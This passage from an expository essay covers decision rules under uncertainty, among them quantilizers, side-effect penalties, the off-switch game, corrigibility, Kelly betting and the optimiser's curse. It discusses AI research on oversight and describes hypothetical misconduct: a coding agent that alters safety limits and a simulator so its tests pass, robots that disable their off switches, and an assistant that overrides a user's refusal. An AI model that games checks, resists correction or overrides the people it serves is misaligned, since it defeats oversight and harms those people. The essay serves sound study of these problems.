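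When the uncertainty that data cannot remove is large compared with the sampling noise, infinitely many rules share the smallest maximum regret, so minimax regret does not settle which one to use. All of these rules that respond to the evidence in a natural way must split the population, or randomise, for some results. In an example that uses published numbers, a policymaker has an estimate from a neighbouring country with a standard error of 3.9 points, and the true effects in the two countries may differ by up to 18.75 points. If the estimate is a gain of 20 points, one optimal rule gives the new policy to everybody and another gives it to about 92% of people.

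Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest breaking the tie in favour of the rule that splits the population least often. In this example, that rule introduces the policy for everyone when the estimated range of effects lies entirely above zero and for no one when it lies entirely below. It splits the population only when the range includes zero. For some other data, the rule comes close to Manski's formula, which remains the only solution when the policymaker knows the bounds exactly. The tie-break is sensible, but it rests on a dislike of splitting that does not follow from minimax regret.

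### Treating like people differently

That dislike often has an ethical basis. When a planner divides patients at random, people with the same condition and prospects receive different treatments. Manski reports that nobody minds when an investor diversifies, but that his proposal to diversify the treatment of people is controversial. He says this is because it seems to violate the principle that equals deserve equal treatment.

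Manski answers that the principle of equal treatment has two readings. A random draw treats people equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of each treatment, but they then receive different things. Democracies usually insist on equality after the fact, as when two people with the same income and deductions owe the same tax. But they also accept random tax audits, random calls for jury service and draft lotteries. Medical ethics allows randomised trials when doctors do not know which treatment is better, which is also when Manski would divide the patients.

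Manski's most extreme example is an imaginary disease, x-pox, that infects a whole community and kills everyone who goes without effective treatment. One of two treatments cures it, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, they all live or all die, but if it gives each treatment to half of them, half the community certainly survives. The community can hedge this way, but a single patient can't. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

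The case for dividing the community weakens once the agency has a credence about which treatment works. If it is 60% confident in the first treatment, a patient who draws the second has a 40% chance of living instead of 60%, and she could fairly complain that the agency lowered her chances in order to hedge. The agency can answer her only if losing the whole community would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, which makes the payoff concave. For example, if the community's value is the square root of the fraction that survives, saving half for certain scores 0.71, while giving everyone the first treatment has an expected score of 0.60.

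Manski argues that dividing the patients becomes more attractive if the infection comes in two waves, because the first wave reveals which treatment works and everyone in the second wave can then receive it. In the x-pox case, however, giving the whole first wave one treatment would reveal this just as surely. With ordinary treatments, the planner must give the new one to some people to learn about it, but a reliable comparison may require far fewer people than minimising the largest regret would.

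## The case for limiting optimisation or handing the decision back

A central banker may be unsure how strongly interest rates affect inflation, but she knows where she wants inflation to be. An agent can also have the wrong goal. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program built to make money on the stock market that takes no account of whether its trades cause a crash. Its beliefs about share prices may be accurate, but its objective leaves out something its owner cares about, so a more thorough search for profitable trades is more likely to find a harmful one.

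An agent in this position can search less hard, avoid actions with large side effects, or let a person decide.

### Choosing at random from the best of a trusted set

The oldest way to limit optimisation is satisficing, which Herbert Simon described in 1956. A satisficer takes the first action whose estimated value passes some threshold. This shortens the search, but the first action over the threshold may still be terrible. A satisficer might even build a maximiser, because maximising is an effective way to pass a threshold.

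Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more exact rule in a 2016 paper. Her agent, a quantilizer, starts from a trusted distribution that gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution and picks from that fraction at random. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

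Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and *P*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top fraction multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/*q*, so *P*(*a*) is never more than *γ*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be a hidden cost, meaning harm that the agent's estimates leave out. As long as this cost is never negative,

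Σₐ *P*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σₐ *γ*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

An agent that picks from the top 10% therefore has an expected hidden harm of at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. The agent doesn't need to know what the hidden harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose a person would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, whose estimated scores run from 0.1 to 100 in steps of 0.1. The top-scoring plan exploits a loophole and causes hidden harm of 1,000, while the others cause none.

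| How the agent chooses | Average score | Average hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan, at random | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |
| From the top 10% | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| From the top 1% | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| The highest score | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best fraction in this example is about 14%, where the net result is 85.9. If the hidden cost were 4,000, the best fraction would be about 28%, even though one plan in 1,000 is flawed in both cases. The right amount of restraint depends on how bad the flaw is and how much score the agent gives up by widening its choice.

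Randomising helps here despite the proof that no mixture beats the best single action, because that proof takes the estimated values as given. A maximiser could object that the agent should correct its estimates instead. If the agent thought all 1,000 plans equally likely to be the flawed one, each would have an expected hidden harm of 1, and it should take the plan with the highest score. If it thought high-scoring plans more suspect, it should lower their scores and then take the best. The objection is fair when the agent can say how suspect each plan is. The quantilizer is for an agent that can't. Like the robust policies of the previous section, it protects against the worst case, in which the search leads to the harmful plan.

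By that standard, quantilizing is the best available policy. If an agent made some action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the trusted distribution does, all the hidden cost might fall on that action, and the bound would fail. The agent therefore can't exceed this limit for any action, and it gets the highest expected score by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows and the rest none.

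### Where the bound gives little protection

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random draw is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked any particular apple. That safety depends on the heap, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. Human behaviour is an obvious candidate, but if ordinary actions do large hidden harm, a limit of 10 times that harm is not reassuring. For example, everyday actions might have large harmful effects in the distant future that equally large benefits cancel out on average. A quantilizer could then keep most of the harm and lose the benefits.

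Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. An agent that picks from the top 12.5% makes any action at most 8 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If it makes two such choices separately, it can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its trusted distribution is a fair coin. No single trade can be more than twice as likely as under the coin. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and runs the file as a program once it holds a million entries, the trades could spell out malicious software, which a million coin tosses would practically never do. Treating the whole sequence as one choice restores the bound, but the agent then has to rank whole sequences, which is far harder.

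A designer also cannot safely find the right fraction by lowering *q* until something goes wrong. According to *Embedded Agency*, some of the ways a score differs from what people want appear only under strong optimisation, so tests with weak optimisation may not reveal them.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilizers restrict an agent's planning uniformly and so significantly reduce its performance, and it does not expect them to be worth that loss. This is a forecast, since few methods of limiting optimisation have been tried in leading AI systems. But the mathematics of quantilizers supports it for ambitious tasks, because the limit on harmful actions also applies to brilliant ones. If a human researcher has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on a cure for a disease, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of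 what the researcher might do has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Quantilizers suit tasks where doing somewhat better than a competent person is enough.

### When full optimisation of a proxy ends in catastrophe

A capable agent with no restraint may do worse than one that knows nothing, as *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves under stated conditions. In the paper's model, a designer's preferences between outcomes are too complex to write down, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, a score that approximates them, and fixes it in advance. The agent then learns how the world works and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy score.

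Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The best expected result of such an uninformed policy is the "contemporary value", roughly the value of leaving the world as it is. A superintelligent robot might instead understand the world perfectly but maximise an arbitrary score, such as the output of a random network that rates camera images. It would rearrange everything into whatever pattern scores highest. The best expected result of pursuing an arbitrary score is the "primordial value". The researchers have in mind cases where this is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. An agent's performance is catastrophic if its expected result falls below a safety threshold between these two values.

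Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain if a fully optimising agent is to stay above the threshold. In bits, the minimum is

(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))].

Here *v* is the safety threshold, *w* is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation, and *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* arises because any outcome the designer picks out will probably be impossible to reach, so the proxy must also identify many alternatives.

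With a threshold of 0.5, *w* = 0.001 and *p* equal to one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A designer could easily supply that much. The theorem becomes alarming only with much more extreme figures, which Marklund and colleagues think are realistic. They suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

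They also describe a possible failure. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing simulated safety tests. Most of the cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a huge blackout. The company could amend the reward to rule out this trick, but it could not list every other trick in advance.

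The theorem assumes that outcomes have independent values, so an agent that learns one is good learns nothing about the others. It also assumes that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether the agent can reach it. Real preferences are much more regular. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups, where the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not between groups. They argue that this barely helps their coding agent, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same circumstances. That argument is weakest for broad groups. If "the grid runs much as it does today" counts as one group, a capable agent can almost always reach it, so *p* is close to 1 and the minimum shrinks to a few bits. The mechanism in the theorem is real, but how often it operates depends on how well an agent generalises from what people have told it.

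A second theorem concerns the right amount of restraint. The agent now maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy score) − (distance from the starting policy),

where the starting policy picks at random among the best uninformed policies, and the distance is a statistical measure of how far the agent's choice probabilities have moved from it. The weight *λ* is the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent keeps the starting policy and gets the contemporary value. At very high pressure it becomes the full optimiser, with catastrophic results if the proxy contains too little information. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the designer's budget of information, some proxy within that budget and some positive *λ* give a better result than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the uninformed policies are not all sure to turn out equally good. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

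In the quantilizer example, too, the best result lies between imitation and full optimisation. But the theorem shows only that a good setting exists. It does not show how to find that setting, how much the agent would gain, or how *λ* relates to the agent's credence that its proxy is wrong. Developers already apply similar restraint when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or stop the training early. A later section reports experiments on how errors in the reward affect trained agents.

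### Penalising side effects

Keeping an agent close to familiar behaviour rules out harmless novelty along with the harmful kind. Attainable Utility Preservation, a method that Alex Turner and colleagues published in 2020, instead penalises an action for how much it changes what the agent could achieve on other objectives. The designer picks a set of auxiliary objectives and a default action, such as doing nothing. The penalty for action *a* is

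Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*a*) − *Qᵢ*(default)|,

where *Qᵢ*(*a*) is how well the agent could do on auxiliary objective *i* after taking action *a*. The agent subtracts *λ* times this penalty, usually after rescaling it, from the action's ordinary score. Gains count as well as losses, so an action that greatly increases the agent's power is penalised too.

Suppose a warehouse robot can fetch a box by knocking through a stack of crates, which scores 12, or by going round it, which scores 10. Knocking through changes what the robot could attain on three other objectives by 4, 3 and 1, for a penalty of 8. Going round has a penalty of 2, and waiting scores 0 with no penalty. If the penalty is multiplied by a weight *λ*, without rescaling, the two routes are worth 12 − 8*λ* and 10 − 2*λ*. The robot knocks through the stack if *λ* is below 1/3, goes round it if *λ* is between 1/3 and 5, and does nothing if *λ*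 is higher. A designer who doesn't know these figures has no principled way to choose *λ*.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. They also replace the auxiliary objectives with scores from any set of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. After each step, the weight changes according to

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(loss − *α*),

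where the loss runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1, *α* is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustments. With *α* = 0.1, one full violation raises the weight by as much as nine harmless steps lower it, so the weight holds steady only when about one step in ten is a violation.

Let *λ̄* be the weight at which the agent always takes the default action. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first *T* steps is at most

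*α* + [(*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1]/*T*,

where *λ*₀ is the starting weight. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require that the default action is always harmless, that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from it, and that the system sees each loss accurately. It also takes time to become useful. If *λ̄* = 0.8, *λ*₀ = 0 and *η* = 0.1, a 5% target guarantees a rate of no more than 14% after 100 steps and 5.9% after 1,000.

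They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals, sometimes by unethical means. One Claude model rated the possible moves, and five instances of a smaller one scored them for harm, honesty and similar concerns. A move counted as a violation if it did more harm than the least harmful one available. The table gives averages over ten 100-step runs of one game.

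| Rule | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least harmful move | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a 15% target, the agent earned about as much as it did without any penalty and committed far fewer violations. The larger model also detected the violations that drove the adjustments, so the result depends partly on that model's judgment.

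This method sets the level of caution by the agent's record, not by the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Its weakness is that it allows harm up to the tolerated rate. After a run of harmless steps the weight falls, and it can keep falling until something goes wrong. That may be acceptable for small, frequent harms, but not for a disaster that must not happen even once. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

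### The value of letting someone else decide

An agent that doubts its objective can ask the person whose objective it is meant to serve. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when it should. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the off switch.

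Suppose the robot has credence 0.6 that an act is worth +10 to the human and 0.4 that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide and the human always judges correctly, the good act goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because it removes the 40% chance of losing 10.

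Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who judges perfectly is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some credence both to the act being good and to its being bad, so even a very confident robot should wait. But this holds only if the human's decision depends on whether the act is good. A robot that treats the off switch as a random event has no reason to preserve it, because waiting would then be no better than the best of the other options.

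Now suppose the judge makes mistakes, blocking a good act or allowing a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when *e* = 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. The threshold for the judge's error rate always equals the robot's chance of being wrong when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot would otherwise act. The robot should defer completely if the judge's error rate is below that threshold and not at all if it is above.

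When the stakes are unequal, the error rate below which a judge is worth waiting for no longer matches the robot's own chance of being wrong. Suppose the robot thinks an act has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting for a judge who is wrong with probability *e* has an expected value of 9(1 − *e*) − 5*e* = 9 − 14*e*. The robot should therefore wait if the judge is wrong less than about 36% of the time, even though it thinks its own chance of being wrong is only 10%.

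Some judges are too unreliable to consult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also analyse a more realistic human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the act's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

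*σ*² × (how strongly the human's approval responds to the act's value) − |*μ*| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot).

More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, while a strong expectation either way makes it less attractive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

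In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence exactly. Making it more doubtful than the evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that these results assume too much about the robot and its access to the human's wishes. He adapts an example from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, in which an AI assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking Alice first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since she will approve with probability 0.9 and an approved booking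 is worth 45 on average.

The advantage is so small that a slightly noisy line removes it. If Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability *m*, asking and then obeying is worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − *m*) + 0.1 × (−5) × *m* = 40.5 − 41*m*,

which is less than 40 once *m* exceeds about 1.2%. With a 2% error rate, Rob should book the hotel even after hearing what sounds like a no. Most of the refusals he hears are genuine, but Alice would lose only 5 on average from an unwanted booking and would miss out on 45 if he had misheard her. Rob can therefore value Alice's answer as evidence and still have reason to override it.

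Neth also questions whether an AI agent would always want the evidence. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its credences correctly. An agent that gives special weight to bad outcomes, or that lacks precise credences, may avoid information because it might be misleading. Building an agent to guard against the worst case could therefore remove its reason to consult anyone. Even an agent that maximises expected value may sometimes refuse free information if it suspects that it will process the information badly. These are reasons to doubt the guarantee, but they don't show that such agents would usually refuse to defer.

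### When the agent thinks it has learned enough

MIRI raises a more basic objection. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an account for general readers, describes it as a response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. The robot defers to people because it can learn what they want from their decisions. It could learn the same thing by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it will learn nothing new from their decisions. If it is still uncertain about what they want, it will average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the result like a fixed objective.

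The earlier example shows how the incentive disappears. Waiting for a judge who errs 10% of the time is worth 6 − 1 = 5. It would be worth 6 if the robot could instead disable its switch, study the human until it knew for certain whether the act was good, and only then decide. A robot that expects to have this option later also has a reason to avoid being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the problem, and say an important limitation of their model is that the human's decision is the only source of information.

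A defender can reply that a robot no longer needs an off switch once it has correctly learned what people want, but it can learn this only if its starting beliefs allow for the right answer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It will accept advice about colour, but no protest will convince it that people don't want the paperclips, because it gives that possibility no credence. Uncertainty protects people only if it covers the mistake the designers actually made, and designers who could be sure that it did would have less need of an off switch.

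Making people's wishes impossible to learn by observation would not help either. If the robot believes that human behaviour reveals little about what people want, it has little reason to treat their use of the switch as informative.

Deference is easier to defend when the human knows something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may still lack a crucial fact about the world, and may choose a course the person knows to be disastrous. It can keep deferring as long as people have such facts, though the argument for doing so weakens as the robot becomes better informed than they are. Marklund and colleagues suggest using feedback and questions to update the proxy continually while the agent works. This would catch some mistakes that a fixed proxy would lock in, but it doesn't settle what happens when the agent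 thinks it has nothing more to ask.

Another option is to train the agent directly to accept correction, so that its cooperation doesn't depend on calculating what it might learn. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its developers or users try to correct it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that developers could train for this through their choice of examples and rewards, without new algorithms. The hope is that there is a clear difference between being corrigible and merely appearing so, and that training on familiar cases will therefore carry over to new ones. The same document warns that corrigibility may not arise by default, because an agent can often pursue its present goal better by preventing people from changing it. Training may avoid the objection about learning, but it gives up the support of a theorem, so developers would have to check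 empirically what the agent has learned.

### Deciding when to ask

In the off-switch game, waiting carries no penalty and being switched off is always worth 0, but neither is true in general. Google DeepMind's guidance points out that stopping an agent that is driving a car towards a wall is not enough, because something else must then steer. Handing control to a simpler, more reliable system may not work either if the first agent has created a situation that only it can manage.

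The guidance suggests that agents clarify what a user wants before starting a task, explain their plans, and ask for approval before consequential actions such as expensive purchases. According to the guidance, this will probably become harder to sustain as agents improve, because users may prefer not to be interrupted.

Rob's hotel booking shows why the size of the decision matters as well as the agent's confidence. Asking Alice over a perfect line gains 0.5, which is less than the 1 she loses by being interrupted. If the booking's values were ten times as large and the interruption stayed the same, asking would gain 5 and be well worth it. Rob is 90% sure in both cases that she would approve, but he should ask only in the second.

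## Payoffs under which the best share equals the credence

An agent with 60% credence in a view should put 60% of its resources behind that view if two conditions hold. The resources behind each view must matter only if that view is true, and the payoff must grow as the logarithm of the amount. A logarithm rises by the same step whenever the amount doubles, so going from $10 to $20 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Under other payoffs, the best share can range from the whole budget to an equal split regardless of credence.

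### A gambler with a private wire

The result comes from the study of gambling. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games before the bookmakers do, over a wire that sometimes garbles them. The teams are evenly matched, so a winning bet doubles the stake.

Suppose the wire is right 60% of the time. The gambler maximises his expected wealth by betting everything on every game, and each bet multiplies that expectation by 1.2. After ten games, he can expect 6.2 times his original fortune. But that average comes from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the fortune and a 99.4% chance of having nothing, and if he keeps playing he is certain to go broke eventually.

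Kelly had the gambler bet a fixed fraction *f* of his wealth instead. Each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + *f* and each loss by 1 − *f*. In the long run he wins 60% of his bets, so the logarithm of his wealth grows per game by

0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*).

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. He would get the same result by betting 60% of his money on the team the wire names and 40% on its opponent. Either way, he finishes with 1.2 times his starting wealth if the wire is right and 0.8 times if it is wrong.

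The same reasoning covers any number of outcomes, provided that exactly one of them happens. Let *pₛ* be the probability of outcome *s*, *aₛ* the share of wealth that the gambler puts on it, and *αₛ* the amount that each dollar returns if *s* occurs. The expected logarithm of his growth is

Σₛ *pₛ* log(*aₛαₛ*) = Σₛ *pₛ* log *aₛ* + Σₛ *pₛ* log *αₛ*.

His shares don't affect the second sum, so he can ignore the odds. Moving a little money from outcome *t* to outcome *s* raises the first sum if *pₛ*/*aₛ* is greater than *pₜ*/*aₜ*. At the best division, these ratios must therefore all be equal. The shares and the probabilities each add up to 1, so *aₛ* = *pₛ*.

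The rule fails if the bookmaker takes a cut. Suppose a winning bet returns $1.80 per dollar instead of $2. With the same wire, a gambler following Kelly's method now keeps 90% of his money, bets 10% on the team that the wire names and bets nothing on its opponent. Betting on both teams was a free way to hold money back when a winning bet returned $2, but now it would cost him the bookmaker's cut.

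### The same sum in Nash bargaining

The logarithm of the weighted Nash product that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use is

Σᵢ *pᵢ* log(gain on theory *i*),

which is Kelly's sum with moral theories in place of outcomes.

Jane's budget shows the match. Giving *d* of her 100 units to deworming scores 100 + 4*d* on her first theory and 500 − 4*d* on her second. If disagreement would leave each theory with its worst available score, which is 100 in both cases, the gains are 4*d* and 4(100 − *d*). She therefore maximises

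0.6 log(4*d*) + 0.4 log(4(100 − *d*)).

The 4s separate out as constants, just as the odds did, and the best *d* is 60. Multiplying one theory's scores by a million would only add another constant and leave the best *d* unchanged. This is why the bargainer needs no common scale for the theories, just as the gambler can ignore the odds.

Whether the best share equals the credence depends on the disagreement point. If disagreement would score 0 on both theories, Jane maximises 0.6 log(100 + 4*d*) + 0.4 log(500 − 4*d*), and the best *d* is 65 rather than 60. Each charity has some value on both theories, so giving all the money to one theory's favourite still scores above 0 on the other. Once her credence in the first theory reaches five-sixths, she should give everything to deworming.

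Some disagreement points can even give the whole budget to a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false. Suppose that on a theory with 99% credence, two causes score 1,001 and 1,000, and disagreement scores 0. On a theory with 1% credence, the second cause is better than the first, and disagreement is no worse than the first. The Nash formula then gives everything to the second cause. On the 99% theory, both causes improve on disagreement so much that the difference between them barely affects the logarithm. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is less prone to fanaticism than maximising expected value, but not immune to it.

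### A scale from one option to equal shares

The logarithm belongs to a family of payoffs that economists use to describe attitudes to risk. The value of an amount *w* is

*w*^(1 − *g*)/(1 − *g*),

where a higher *g* means that extra units lose value faster. With *g* = 0, the payoff is a straight line. With *g* = 0.5, it is proportional to the square root, which valued the rich man's ducats in the first section. The formula doesn't work at *g* = 1, but as *g* approaches 1 it ranks choices in the same way as the logarithm, which takes its place there.

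Suppose again that the money behind each view matters only if that view is true, and that a dollar goes equally far on each. One more dollar behind view *s* then adds *pₛaₛ*^(−*g*) to the expected payoff. At the best division this figure is the same for every view, so

*aₛ* is proportional to *pₛ*^(1/*g*).

For credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio of the two shares is 4^(1/*g*). For each value of *g*, the table gives the share of the more probable view and what that value means for an ordinary gamble.

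| *g* | Sure amount as good as an even chance of 25 or 100 | Best share at credence 0.8 | Best share at credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 27 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

As *g* falls to 0, the agent puts everything on the more probable view, which is the argmax choice when a dollar goes equally far on both. As *g* grows, the agent increasingly considers only the worst result, and the division approaches one half each, which is also the maximin division here. The share equals the credence only at *g* = 1, apart from special cases such as equal credences. At *g* = 2, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the credences, and the same pattern appears in the next section as a rule for dividing search effort.

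The logarithm is also the only member of the family for which the best shares don't depend on the stakes. If a dollar behind view *s* does *αₛ* units of good, the best share is proportional to *pₛ*^(1/*g*) × *αₛ*^((1 − *g*)/*g*). If two views are equally probable and a dollar does four times as much good on the first, the first should get 80% of the money at *g* = 0.5, 50% at *g* = 1 and 33% at *g* = 2. A very cautious agent spends less where a dollar does more good, because a small amount is enough to avoid a bad result there. Someone who wants shares to follow credences whatever the stakes therefore needs the logarithmic payoff, since a slightly different degree of caution would make the shares depend on the stakes.

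### When a logarithmic payoff is justified

Kelly used the logarithm because gains compound, and did not argue that gamblers value money logarithmically. Each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth, so the logarithms of the multipliers add up and average out over many bets. A gambler who bets Kelly's fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always bets a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

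The advice changes if the gambler cannot reinvest his winnings. Kelly's example is a man whose wife limits him to betting one dollar a week. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. With a wire that is right 60% of the time and no bookmaker's cut, he can expect to make $20 over 100 weeks. If he splits each dollar 60:40 between the teams, he can expect only $4, and in the long run he is certain to make less than he would by not splitting.

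A donor who gives part of her salary each year is closer to Kelly's gambler who bets a dollar a week and can't reinvest his winnings. This year's gift may do a lot of good, but it doesn't usually increase her budget for later gifts. Kelly's argument also depends on errors averaging out over many bets, which mistakes about moral theories don't do. The moral case for proportional shares must therefore rest on something other than compounding.

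Another reason to use a logarithm is the danger of ruin. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent with this payoff puts some money on every possible outcome, and puts a millionth of its money on a one-in-a-million outcome. This suits a gambler who must stop playing when his money runs out, but not Jane, whose gift still scores 100 on the second theory if all of it goes to deworming.

The best reason for a donor is that charities run out of good opportunities. Suppose each doubling of a charity's total funding adds the same value, and that each of Jane's theories now cares only about its own favourite. If other donors already give *B* units to each charity, she maximises

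0.6 log(*B* + *d*) + 0.4 log(*B* + 100 − *d*), so *d* = 60 + 0.2*B*.

If nobody else gives, she should split her money 60:40. If each charity already has 100 units, she should give 80 of hers to deworming, and if each has 200 or more, she should give all of it. If she has enough money, 60% of the combined funding goes to deworming. A logarithmic payoff therefore supports splitting the combined funding in proportion to credence, but a small donor should usually concentrate on the charity furthest below its share.

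### The highest estimate is usually too high

The calculations so far take the agent's estimates as given. But estimates contain errors, and an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their example, three options each have a true value of 0, and each estimate is unbiased, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 such options, the gap grows to about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

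The gap shrinks when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. If they are two standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 92% of the time and overestimates by 0.21. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

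Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent believed before making it. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, then

corrected estimate = *k* × estimate + (1 − *k*) × prior expectation, where *k* = 1/(1 + (spread of errors/spread of true values)²).

titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), a blog post for general readers, tests the formula on imaginary charities. Their true effects have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The estimates for well-studied charities have errors with a standard deviation of 50, so *k* = 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For speculative charities, the errors have a standard deviation of 200, so *k* = 0.2, and an estimate of 600 lives becomes 120.

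When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers expectations without changing which option comes first. It does change the choice in a simulation with 15 speculative and 15 well-studied charities. Over 10,000 runs, an evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and usually a well-studied one would have been better. After the correction, the evaluator chose a well-studied charity about 90% of the time and the better kind about 75% of the time.

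After correcting the estimates, the evaluator still gives all the money to the charity with the highest one. This supports the maximiser's claim that doubt should change the estimates and not the decision rule. The spreads are hard to find because nobody observes true effects directly, but an evaluator with many similar estimates can sometimes work them out. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 112 and the evaluator knows that the errors have one of 50, the true effects must have one of about √(112² − 50²) = 100. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops a method of this type for batches of experiments, with a correction that varies from one experiment to the next.

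For charities, the necessary data are scarce. As titotal points out, good records of predicted and actual results exist mainly where uncertainty was already small. The curse is weaker when estimates share errors, so a correction that treats the errors as independent is too large. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13 because they rest largely on follow-ups to a single experiment. That adjustment alone is large enough to determine where a donor like Jane gives.

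### Betting less than Kelly's fraction

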